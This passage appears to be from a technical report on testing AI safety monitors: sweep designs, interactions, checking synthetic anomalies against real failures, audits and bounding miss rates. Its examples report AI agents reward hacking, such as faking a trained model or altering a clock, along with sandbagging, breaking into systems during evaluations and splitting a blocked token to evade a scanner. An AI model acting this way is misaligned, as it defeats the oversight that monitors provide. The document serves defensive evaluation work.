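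Saltelli and Annoni made this point geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Let every axis run from 0 to 1, with the baseline in the middle. No condition in the sweep is more than ½ from the centre, so a ball of radius ½ contains the whole sweep. In n dimensions, the ball fills this share of the cube of all combinations:

π<sup>n/2</sup> / (2<sup>n</sup> Γ(n/2 + 1))

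Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The ball fills 78.5% of a square, 52.4% of a cube and about 0.25% of a ten-dimensional cube. The rest of the cube consists of corners, where several attributes are far from their baselines at once. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) points out that even 0.25% overstates the sweep's coverage, because the sweep only moves along ten lines through the centre of the ball.

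The argument shows how much room there is for surprises, but not whether there are any. Any 41 points have zero volume, even if they are scattered at random. The tested points are useful if their results predict the results elsewhere.

### A miss that neither sweep finds

In this invented example, a monitor reads agent transcripts, and the baseline is a blatant act in a short transcript.

| | Short transcript | Long transcript |
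|---|---|---|
| Blatant act | 95% | 90% |
| Subtle act | 85% | 30% |

A one-at-a-time sweep measures every cell except the bottom right one. The tester sees that subtlety lowers detection by 10 points and length by 5, and concludes that neither matters much. If the two effects added up, the monitor would detect 85 + 90 − 95 = 80% of subtle acts in long transcripts, but it detects 30%.

The interaction is the effect of length on subtle acts minus its effect on blatant ones:

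(30 − 85) − (90 − 95) = −50 percentage points

When detection rates are near 50%, 100 independent cases in each cell give a 95% interval of about 14 percentage points either way for the difference between two cells. Interactions generally need more data than single effects. Measuring an interaction as precisely as that difference takes four times as many cases in total.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose another monitor detects 98% of anomalies at baseline, 90% after either of two changes, and 62% after both. In percentage points, the interaction is −20. But the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall from 3.9 to 2.2 to 0.5, so each change lowers them by 1.7 whether or not the other is present. This can happen if each change removes a fixed amount of evidence and the monitor has much more than it needs at baseline. In the transcript example, adding the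 effects in log-odds predicts 73% instead of 80%, which is still far above 30%.

### Designs that change several attributes at once

| Design | Conditions | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Full factorial, 3 axes with 5 levels | 125 | The other seven axes |
| Full factorial, 5 axes with 2 levels | 32 | Middle levels and the other five axes |
| Half of that factorial | 16 | The same, and some effects are inseparable |
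| Covering array for all pairs, 10 axes with 5 levels | At least 25 | Failures that need three or more attributes |
| Covering array for all triples, 10 axes with 5 levels | At least 125 | Failures that need four or more attributes |
| Morris screening, 10 axes, 10 starting points | 110 | Which axes interact |
| Random sampling | Any number | Rare combinations |

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen levels, so it can measure every interaction among the axes. It also uses its cases efficiently. With 25 cases in each of 32 conditions, comparing the two levels of any axis uses all 800 cases, 400 at each level.

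A fractional factorial design leaves out some of the combinations, but this causes aliasing, which means that two effects become impossible to tell apart. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes a design that sets the third axis to the product of the first two, with the levels coded as −1 and +1. In the transcript example, with language as the third axis, the blatant act in a short transcript and the subtle act in a long one would be in Turkish, and the other two combinations would be in English. Even if language had no effect, the average detection rate would be 62.5% in Turkish and 87.5% in English, so the tester would wrongly attribute the 25-point loss to Turkish instead of the interaction between subtlety and length.

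Larger fractions are safer. With five axes, the tester can run the 16 combinations in which the fifth level is the product of the other four. According to *Fractional factorial designs*, this aliases each single effect with a four-way interaction and each two-way interaction with a three-way one, but no two-way interactions with each other. The results are easy to interpret if the three-way and four-way interactions are small, but the tester can't confirm that from this design alone.

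A covering array is a set of tests that includes every pair, or every triple, of levels at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One rule forbids some combinations, which leaves 34, and 9 tests are enough to include every permitted pair. Such rules are also useful for monitor tests, since some levels can't occur together.

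Ten axes with five levels each have 1,125 pairs of levels from different axes. Each test includes 45 of these pairs, so an array that covers them all needs at least 25 tests, and usually somewhat more. The one-at-a-time sweep uses 41 conditions and covers only 405 pairs.

Covering arrays suit programs that fail every time a bad pair occurs. If a monitor misses only half of the anomalies with a bad pair, a single test of that pair has a 50% chance of finding nothing, so the tester should run each test on several hosts. When a test produces a miss, any of its 45 pairs could be responsible. The tester should then return one attribute at a time to its baseline to find the cause.

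Morris screening repeats a small one-at-a-time test from many starting points. As Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, explain, the tester picks a random combination x, moves each axis i by a step Δ, and calculates its elementary effect:

e<sub>i</sub>(x) = [y(x with axis i moved by Δ) − y(x)] / Δ

Here y would be the detection rate. With p axes and l starting points, the method takes l × (p + 1) conditions. The tester then computes the mean and standard deviation of each axis's effects. If both are small, the axis probably matters little. A large standard deviation means that the effect depends on the starting point, either because the axis interacts with another or because the detection rate changes nonlinearly along it. These statistics don't distinguish between the two explanations.

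Engineers use this method mostly on simulations that always give the same output for the same input, whereas a detection rate also varies by chance. With ten independent hosts per condition and a rate near 50%, the difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points from chance alone, so the tester has to compare the observed spread with that. Yu and Joseph also show that random starting points can leave large gaps, and they propose designs that spread the points more evenly.

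Random sampling draws a level for every axis in every case. In 2,000 cases, any given pair of levels appears about 80 times, a triple about 16 times and a combination of four levels about 3 times. Random sampling is the best of these designs for estimating an overall detection rate, if the tester draws each level as often as it occurs in actual use. However, it produces few cases of a rare combination, even a disastrous one.

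### How many attributes a failure needs

Most failures in ordinary software seem to need only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97% of the faults, and no failure needed more than four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance.

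The medical figure covers only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other records lacked the detail needed to count the conditions. Failures with complicated causes may well be overrepresented among the records Kuhn and colleagues couldn't use.

The rule may also not carry over to learned monitors. A program typically fails because its code mishandles a specific condition, such as NIST's example "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2". A learned monitor may instead add up many weak clues. Suppose its evidence for an anomaly averages 2 standard deviations above the alarm threshold, and each of ten changes lowers that average by 0.4 standard deviations. The monitor detects 97.7% of anomalies at baseline, 94.5% after one change, 50% after five and 2.3% after ten. Because detection declines gradually, no specific number of conditions triggers the failure.

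Two recent studies tested learned models on combinations, though neither tested safety monitors. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models questions about photographs. They altered the photograph in 20 ways (five types of change at four strengths) and the question in 20 ways, then tested all 400 combinations. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly both originally and after each of the 40 single changes, it failed on 28.7% in at least one combination. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8%. Across all combined tests of these questions, the two models failed only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the time, respectively.

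When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, so most are not random. But each question had 400 further chances to fail, and another 400 single changes would presumably have caused some failures too, so the 26% to 29% doesn't measure interaction alone.

Testing only the strongest changes missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% and 11.4% failed in a weaker combination. One reason is that a stronger setting doesn't include the weaker one's changes, since it may put typing errors in different words.

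Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose 25 combined tests for each question. For the two Qwen models, covering arrays found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, and starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%. Ordering the tests based on which combinations had caused failures in the other three models found about 80%. Anyone testing a new version of a monitor should therefore start with the combinations that caused earlier versions to fail.

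In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) had more success predicting the effects of combined changes. They measured the accuracy of five image and text classifiers under one or two changes at a time, then trained a small model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four. The model's average error over large groups of tests was below 7%, but it reached 11 percentage points in one group where all three changes were strong.

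The two results are compatible because a classifier's average accuracy can be predictable even when which inputs it gets wrong is not. For a monitor, predictions from simpler tests may be good enough to estimate a detection rate, but they can't guarantee that a specific dangerous act will trigger an alarm. Arif and colleagues used results for every pair of changes, so their success doesn't show that testing single changes is enough.

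### What single-axis sweeps are good for

One-at-a-time sweeps remain useful because they need few resources and anybody can read the resulting curve. They also show the effect of each change directly, whereas if a monitor misses an anomaly after five changes, somebody still has to find out which of them mattered. Yu and Joseph call this method the simplest way to find the important factors, because it requires no statistical model.

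Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time methods only if the system is linear. That requirement is too strict for a five-level sweep, which can follow a curved effect along its own axis. Such a sweep only needs the effects of different axes to add up on some suitable scale. Earlier examples violate even this condition. Xu's monitors needed both a second run and a rule to catch most leaks, and removing one of two redundant safeguards in Xu and Tao's software changed nothing.

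Even if effects do add up, the predictions become too imprecise to be useful when many changes are combined. In the example with ten changes, suppose the tester measures the baseline and each single change on 100 independent cases. The prediction for all ten changes together adds ten measured values and subtracts the baseline nine times, so any error in the baseline is multiplied by nine. The true detection rate is 2.3%, but the 95% interval for the prediction would run from nearly 0% to more than 99%. It is therefore worth running extra cases at the baseline and predicting only combinations of two or three changes.

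### Checking whether the effects add up

To check whether the attributes' effects add in log-odds, the tester converts the sweep's detection rates into log-odds and calculates how far each level shifts them from the baseline. For each combination in a small held-out set, the tester adds the relevant shifts to the baseline, converts the result back into a detection rate, and records this prediction before running the monitor. The set should include some combinations of difficult levels, because two easy levels would probably give high detection whether or not the effects add.

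Arif and colleagues describe a chi-squared test for this comparison, although they predict the combined rate by multiplying the separate rates. For each combination, the tester divides the difference between the observed and predicted rates by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares. With six independent combinations, a total above 12.6 is evidence at the 5% level that the effects are not additive.

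Their formula treats the predicted rate as exact, which would raise too many false alarms after a small sweep. The standard error should therefore include the uncertainty of the prediction, for example by resampling the hosts. They also say the test needs more than 81 cases for a predicted rate of 90% and more than 441 for 98%. With fewer cases, a simulation of the expected counts is safer than the chi-squared table.

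If the monitor produces a numerical score, the tester should also check whether the average scores add up. When a monitor flags every case at every level, only the scores show whether its margin is wide or almost zero.

### A plan for 2,000 monitor calls

This plan assumes ten axes with five levels, and an alarm threshold that the tester has already set on separate clean cases.

| Stage | Calls | What the tester runs |
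|---|---|---|
| 1. False alarms | 200 | Clean hosts, including short and long ones |
| 2. Screening | 440 | Morris screening with 4 starting points, so 44 conditions on 10 hosts each |
| 3. Sweeps | 600 | The three most important axes: 120 cases at the baseline and 40 at each of 12 other levels |
| 4. Held-out combinations | 360 | Six combinations of these axes on 60 hosts each |
| 5. Follow-up | 400 | Depends on stage 4 |

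The tester should screen the axes before running the sweeps because an axis that seems harmless at the baseline can matter elsewhere. The tester should choose the three axes by the average absolute size of each axis's effects, since positive and negative effects could otherwise cancel out. Screening from four starting points can identify only strong effects, so the tester should include an axis that would cause severe harm even if its score is mediocre.

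Of the six held-out combinations, three could combine the difficult levels of two axes (one for each pair of axes), one could combine the difficult levels of all three axes, and two could be drawn at random. This check can detect only large interactions. If the rates were those in the transcript example and the cases were independent, the prediction of 73% would have a 95% interval from about 36% to 93%, so a measured rate of 30% would contradict the prediction but a rate of 55% would not.

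If the predictions hold, the tester uses the last 400 calls on the five weakest conditions, with 80 new hosts for each. If they fail, the tester runs a full factorial on the three axes at two levels each, which takes 320 calls, with 40 hosts in each of the eight conditions. This measures each two-way interaction to within about 22 percentage points. The tester then uses the remaining 80 calls on the worst combination, again with new hosts.

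## Checking synthetic results against real failures

A monitor can pass every level of a sweep and still miss most real failures if they differ from the injected anomalies in a way the tester never thought of. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants from the injected anomalies. The tester may want them to look realistic, to rank monitors in the same order as real failures would, or to give the same miss rate as real failures. Matching the ranking is enough for choosing between two products. Matching the miss rate is the most demanding aim, and an operator needs it before relying on a monitor. Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others.

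### The right order with the wrong miss rate

Suppose three monitors each have a false alarm rate of 5%, and real failures give each monitor half as much evidence as injected failures do. In the bell-curve model, this halves each monitor's sensitivity d′.

| Monitor | d′, injected | Miss rate, injected | d′, real | Miss rate, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 3% | 1.8 | 44% |
| B | 3.0 | 9% | 1.5 | 56% |
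| C | 2.4 | 23% | 1.2 | 67% |

A buyer who picks A based on the injected anomalies makes the right choice. But an operator who tolerates a miss rate of 10% would approve both A and B from the same results, and both miss far more than 10% of real failures.

In *MIMII-Agent*, Purohit, Nishida and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in machine sounds. For each of five types of machine, they had 50 recordings of real faults and made 50 synthetic ones. A language model chose a sound effect, such as squeaking or rattling, to fit a description of the machine, and a program added it to a normal sound. For comparison, they also chose effects at random. They trained their detector only on normal recordings and used its error in reconstructing a clip as the score. The table gives the AUC.

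| Machine | Effect chosen by the model | Effect chosen at random | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Gearbox | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Bearing | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Slide rail | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Valve | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

When the model chooses the effects, the synthetic faults rank the machines in exactly the same order of difficulty as real faults do, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 120. When the effects are random, the order is almost reversed. The synthetic faults therefore have to suit the machine, but even suitable ones are a poor guide to the level of performance on real faults. For bearings, the difference is between an AUC of 0.85, which looks respectable, and one of 0.57, which is not much better than guessing.

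No simple correction would fix this, because the AUC drops by only 0.02 for fans but by 0.25 to 0.28 for the other machines. A tester who had real faults only for fans would conclude that the synthetic results were accurate.

Some of the gap may come from the lack of a matching clean clip for each synthetic anomaly. The method adds its effects to computer-generated normal sounds, but the clean clips in the test are real recordings, so the detector could be reacting partly to the generated sound.

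The experiment also ranks machines, whereas a buyer wants to rank monitors. Purohit and colleagues did try a second method of computing the anomaly score. The original method was better on synthetic faults for four of the five machines, but the new one was better on real faults for four of the five. The differences are 0.06 or less and could easily be chance, but they don't support choosing a monitor by its results on synthetic faults.

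### Realistic images and useful images

Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the ranking of detectors directly in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*. They compared ten detectors built on older image networks, so the scores are now of historical interest. In some tasks, one species of bird or flower was normal and every other species was an anomaly. In others, the detector had to find defects in industrial products. They made synthetic anomalies from normal photographs alone, either by blending two with an image generator or by cutting out a patch and pasting it elsewhere in the same picture.

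Ten detectors form 45 pairs. Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by 45. For birds and for flowers, blended images gave a tau of 0.87, meaning 42 of the 45 pairs were in the same order. When only the most confusable other species counted as an anomaly, tau for birds fell to 0.64. On industrial defects, no correlation was statistically significant.

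The same split appears when the aim is just to find the best detector for each task. Tests on blended images identified the best detector in 109 of 200 bird tasks and 62 of 102 flower tasks, but in only 2 of 27 product tasks. Always choosing the largest network would have been right in 5 of those 27.

Pasted patches identified the best detector in only 3 of the 27 product tasks, although they seemed better suited to the products because real defects are also small and local. In the examples that Fung and colleagues plotted, a network's internal features for the patches also resembled those for real defects more closely.

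Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later studied realism more systematically in *ASBench*, using 12 ways of making artificial defects and five industrial datasets. They trained detectors on the artificial defects and tested them on real ones, so their results are only indirect evidence about using such images as tests. For each method, they calculated six standard image-quality scores and checked whether images with better scores led to better detection.

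Most of the scores did not track detection performance. On MVTec AD, the best-known dataset, five of them had correlations with detection between −0.42 and 0.11. The exception was the Inception Score, which is higher for varied and recognisable images. Its correlation with detection was between 0.53 and 0.69 on three datasets, but close to zero on the other two.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that image quality and detection are uncorrelated, which is a little too strong. With 12 methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. The correlation for one score, the Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far the artificial images are from real ones, had the expected sign on all five datasets. Still, testers can't substitute a good image-quality score for a comparison with real failures.

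### What software testing found out earlier

Software engineers have studied this question for much longer and with many more real faults. In their work, a test suite does roughly what a monitor does, and the injected anomalies are mutants, which are copies of a program with one small artificial change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to".

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, they took a test suite that missed it and added a single test that caught it. They checked whether the improved suite also caught more mutants. If it did, at least one mutant behaved enough like the real fault for the same test to catch both.

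This was the case for 262 of the 357 faults (73%). Another 32 would have needed better rules for making mutants, such as one that swaps two arguments. Just and colleagues saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or incomplete algorithm, which no small edit to a correct program imitates. Sweeps for monitors have the same limitation. Changing one folder name in a command imitates a slip well, but it doesn't imitate an agent that has misunderstood the whole job.

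Just and colleagues also found that test suites which caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues pointed out that a suite with more tests will catch more of both. They drew thousands of test suites for each of 299 real faults in C and Java programs. When the suites varied in size, the correlation between catching mutants and catching the real fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, it fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

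Mutants were still useful for identifying the best test suites. Among suites of equal size, the 10% that caught the most mutants detected real faults more often than the average suite, by 11% in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs. These averages include only faults for which the improvement was statistically significant, 138 of 231 in Java and 59 of 68 in C. The correlation was weak partly because less than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault, so a suite's overall score depended mostly on irrelevant mutants.

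How readily a monitor flags anomalies matters here in the same way as the size of a test suite. A monitor with a low alarm threshold catches more injected anomalies and more real failures, so the two detection rates will be correlated across a group of monitors even if the injected anomalies have nothing else in common with the real failures. The comparison is informative only if all the monitors have the same false alarm rate.

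The gap was much larger for fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding another program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with injected bugs, using more than 83 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained a total of 50 known real bugs. Across the versions of those three programs, the fuzzers found 390 of 440 injected bugs and none of the 50 real ones.

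The likely explanation is where the bugs are placed. The injection tool runs the program on an ordinary input and puts bugs along the path that input takes, so they end up near code that fuzzers reach easily. Someone testing a safety monitor could make the same mistake by placing every harmful act in a short, routine transcript.

The injected bugs also favoured some fuzzers. Many crashed the program only if part of the input equalled a fixed number that was visible in the program's code. AFL, a standard fuzzer, found 15 of 861 bugs by itself and 655 when given a list of the program's constants. A ranking of fuzzers on these bugs would partly measure whether each fuzzer had such a list.

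Injected faults aren't always easier to detect than real ones. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real faults, while automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults. Only one program in that study had real faults, though. A tester therefore can't assume that the real miss rate is at least as high as the miss rate on injected anomalies.

### Natural and prompted misbehaviour in MALT

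MALT is one of the few public collections of agent transcripts that include both natural and artificial cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released it in October 2025. MALT has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks.

METR found the natural cases by searching existing runs for suspiciously high scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from a model that classified transcripts. People then reviewed each case. The search produced 103 examples of reward hacking, in which the agent gets a good score by evading the rules of the task. In one, the agent had to speed up a script that trains a model, and it passed off the original model as the trained one. The search also found smaller numbers of other behaviours, such as giving up with plenty of resources left.

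The 1,505 prompted cases are mostly sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext, or imitate a weaker model. The agent often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so a second model rewrote such passages, turning "I'm supposed to sabotage this" into a statement that the agent wants to sabotage it. METR ran the reasoning from all transcripts through the second model, so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal which ones were harmless. Even after this editing, the agent openly states its bad intentions.

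GPT-5 was the best monitor for both behaviours. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, it caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. There were only about 100 cases of reward hacking, so the true rate for that behaviour could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%.

The natural and prompted groups contain different kinds of behaviour, so comparing them does not show that natural misbehaviour is easier to catch. Reward hacking leaves evidence in the agent's code, whereas sandbagging can look like an honest failure, so hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking but hurt the detection of sandbagging. A fair comparison would need natural and prompted cases of the same behaviour. METR had little success prompting models to reward hack and found no natural examples of the severe kinds of sandbagging.

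METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler strategies. It considers a good result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. The monitors also missed some blatant natural cases. One agent altered the clock so that its program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. The monitor o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0, and its response praised the agent's legitimate improvements.

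Miss rates can also depend heavily on how testers produce the artificial misbehaviour. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured rates from under 1% to 23% on the same tasks, depending on how they produced the transcripts.

### Predicting real failures from the map

These studies disagree too much for a tester to use a conversion factor from any of them, but even a few dozen real failures are enough to check a particular sensitivity map.

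1. **Hold back real failures.** The tester sets some aside before choosing the axes. A failure that inspired an axis has already influenced the map, so it can't test it. Several records of one incident all go into the same group.
2. **Place each failure on the axes.** Two people who haven't seen the monitor's verdicts assign each failure a level on every axis. If no level fits, they mark the failure as off the map.
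3. **Predict its detection.** The tester reads the detection rate from the sensitivity curve, or adds up the shifts in log-odds if the failure differs from the baseline in several ways, and records the prediction.
4. **Run the monitor.** The threshold, prompt and input are the same as in the sweep.
5. **Compare, and add an axis where the errors cluster.** The tester looks for something that the unexpected misses have in common and builds a new anomaly family that varies it.

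Suppose a tester has 75 real cases in which an agent deleted something without permission. Fifteen are off the map, for example because the agent overwrote a file instead of deleting it. That is already an important result, since the sweep supports no prediction for a fifth of the known failures. For the other 60, the comparison looks like this:

| Predicted detection rate | Failures | Expected detections | Actual detections |
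|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The map is about right for the first and last groups. For the middle group, if the predictions were correct, there would be only about a 0.5% chance of eight or fewer detections. The tester reads the 20 transcripts and notices that in nine of them the agent ran a script it had written earlier, so the deletion didn't appear in the command itself. The monitor caught one of these nine and seven of the other eleven.

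This suggests adding an axis for how visible the deletion is. In the same host, the agent could delete the file with a direct command, a script written one step earlier, or a script written 30 steps earlier. The tester needs this sweep because they found the explanation by searching through the misses, and any 20 transcripts have something in common that may not be why the monitor missed them. As with Xu and Tao's repaired test suite, the tester can check whether the improved map is accurate only by using failures they haven't used yet.

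If detection is too low in every group, a missing axis is less likely to be the cause. The tester should first check the false alarm rate on clean cases from the same source as the real failures, because the threshold may work differently on that source. If the false alarm rate is as expected, real failures probably give the monitor less evidence in general, as in the example with the three monitors.

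A small back-test can reveal only large errors. If the predicted detection rate is 80% and the test uses 52 real failures, as Anthropic's did, anything from 36 to 47 detections is compatible with the prediction. A sample of that size is still enough to reveal a gap like the one for bearings or fuzzers.

### Failures that nobody caught

A back-test can use only known failures, and these are often known because a monitor flagged them. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 100 real failures, and people notice 10 of the 40 it misses. The collection then has 70 failures, and the monitor appears to detect 60 of 70, or 86%, when it actually detects 60%. The bias can also lower the measured rate. If the collection consists only of complaints about damage that occurred after the monitor let a command through, the measured detection rate is zero.

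The studies above have this problem too. Just and colleagues narrowed 1,179 bug fixes to 357 faults, partly because they needed an existing test that triggered each one. Bundt and colleagues note that testing on known bugs may favour tools similar to the ones that found them. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 MALT transcripts it presumed harmless without review are mislabelled. That would be about 490, compared with the 171 natural cases that the search found.

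One remedy is to collect failures from sources that don't depend on the monitor, such as user reports or damage that turns up later. If users report 20 of the 100 failures and are equally likely to report flagged and unflagged ones, the monitor will have flagged about 12 of the 20, which gives the correct rate of 60%.

That condition is easy to violate because the monitor can affect which failures people report. An alarm makes people look more closely, so the tester should count only reports from people who didn't know about the alarm. A monitor that blocks commands also prevents the damage that would have led to a report. The tester can avoid both problems by replaying failures from before the operator introduced the monitor. Even then, users mostly notice conspicuous failures. If these are also the failures the monitor catches, the estimate will be too high.

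Random audits avoid this bias because reviewers read a random sample of the cases that the monitor passed, but the sample may have to be very large. Suppose a monitor has checked a million transcripts and reviewers have confirmed 600 of its alarms as real failures. They then audit 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts and find no failures. They can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts contain a failure, but that could still be about 1,000 failures, so the detection rate could be as low as 600 in 1,600, or 38%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 90%, they would have to read about 45,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a failure.

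The tester can make audits more efficient by sampling more heavily from the cases most likely to contain a failure, such as those that score just below the alarm threshold or include risky commands. The tester must then weight each failure found by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers read one in 10 of the risky transcripts and one in 1,000 of the rest, each failure they find counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. They still need to sample some apparently safe cases at random, because a failure that the monitor doesn't detect at all may have a very low score.

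Reviewers miss failures too, and injected anomalies can reveal this. The tester can mix 50 of them into the audit without telling the reviewers which cases are synthetic. If the reviewers find only 40, they probably overlook some real failures as well, so the tester has to raise the estimate of how many failures the monitor missed.

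## Stating what a sweep covers

Other people usually learn the results of a sweep from a sentence or two, such as "the monitor detects 95% of unauthorised deletions". How broad a claim the tester can make depends on what they are willing to assume about untested cases.

### Five claims and their assumptions

In the file-deletion sweep, an agent deletes a file outside the folders the user allowed. Suppose the monitor sees 100 deletions at each of five steps in a 60-step transcript, and flags 70 at step 5, 52 at step 15, 35 at step 30, 50 at step 45 and 75 at step 55. The claims below run from weakest to strongest, and each one also needs the assumptions above it.

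| Claim | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| At step 30, the monitor detects about 35% of these deletions | New cases come from the same procedure and the same pool of hosts |
| At step 20, it detects between 35% and 52% | Detection moves in one direction, or at least smoothly, between tested levels |
| It detects 56% of the deletions in this family | All five positions are equally common |
| It detects 56% of the real deletions on record | Real deletions have the same mix of positions and are as easy to detect as injected ones |
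| It detects 56% of all failures | Untested failures are as easy to detect as tested ones |

Even the claim about step 30 may not hold for the whole pool if the tester picked 100 tidy transcripts because they were easy to edit, since detection may be lower in the rest.

The claim about step 20 fails if the software that feeds the monitor splits transcripts into blocks of 20 steps and a bug drops the last step of each block. The monitor then never receives a deletion at step 20, 40 or 60, although the results at all five tested positions look normal. A fitted curve can also be wrong between tested points, and it relies on more assumptions. In the earlier invented sweep with six levels, the monitor flagged 63% of anomalies at level 4 and 86% at level 5. If detection only rises with level, the rate at level 4.5 is between these figures. The fitted curve's estimate of 77% also depends on the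 shape assumed for the curve.

The detection rate for the whole family depends on where the deletions happen. The same monitor would detect 40% of them if 80% happened at step 30 and 5% at each of the other positions, but 70% if the 80% happened at step 55 instead. The tester should state the distribution of positions, even if it is equal weights chosen for convenience.

Generalising from injected failures to real ones is riskier. Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview reports tests of the monitors that read its internal agents' transcripts. One monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts with dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only 5 of 7 internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risks. The second result is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 29% to 96%, and the two sets contain different behaviour. The comparison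 therefore doesn't prove that the synthetic result fails to transfer, but it does make 100% a poor forecast of the detection rate for real incidents.

The record of real failures may also be incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during evaluations. Its search had missed a set of transcripts, and when Anthropic scanned them in August, it found a fourth incident, from January.

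No sweep can establish that a monitor catches all failures. Another monitor could give the same verdicts as the one being tested on everything in the tested families, yet never flag anything else. The two would get identical results on every test, so the results can't show which one the operator has.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. For example, when a scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running. OpenAI paused access to the model and concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

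### Calculating the overall miss rate

A tester can still calculate how much the untested failures might matter. Suppose every real failure belongs either to exactly one tested family or to none. Let w<sub>i</sub> be family i's share of all real failures and m<sub>i</sub> the monitor's miss rate on that family. Let u be the share of failures outside every family and m<sub>u</sub> the miss rate on those. Missed failures from family i make up w<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub> of all real failures, so the overall miss rate is

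M = w<sub>1</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>m<sub>k</sub> + u m<sub>u</sub>

Here is an invented case with three families:

| Group | Share of real failures | Miss rate | Contribution to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 points |
| Family B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 points |
| Family C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 points |
| Uncovered | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 20 points |
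| Total | 1 | | 10.5 to 30.5 points |

The monitor might catch anywhere from none to all of the failures the sweep doesn't cover, so the overall miss rate lies between 10.5% and 30.5%, before accounting for sampling error.

More cases in families A, B and C can't shrink this range, because its width is u × 1 − u × 0 = u, which doesn't depend on the number of cases. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 7.7% to 33.3% with 100 cases per family, and to 10.2% to 30.8% with 10,000.

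Adding a new family helps much more. If it covers half of the uncovered failures and the monitor misses 30% of that half, the range becomes 13.5% to 23.5%. The lower end rises because the tester now knows about misses that were previously only possible.

The shares matter as much as the miss rates. If the three families really made up 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 of failures, the covered part alone would contribute 21 points. The uncovered share is also only an estimate. In the earlier back-test, 15 of 75 real deletions fell outside the covered families, which is compatible with a true share of about 12% to 31%, and the 75 exclude deletions that nobody noticed.

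Failures in transcripts that the monitor never reads need their own group in the sum, with a miss rate of 100%.

### What companies report

AI companies run monitors of this kind on their own agents, often after the agents have acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis from a research organisation for AI governance, found only two companies that publish information about this, Anthropic and OpenAI. It concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from what is public, and recommends that companies:

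1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the monitoring pipeline sends to human review
3. report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for

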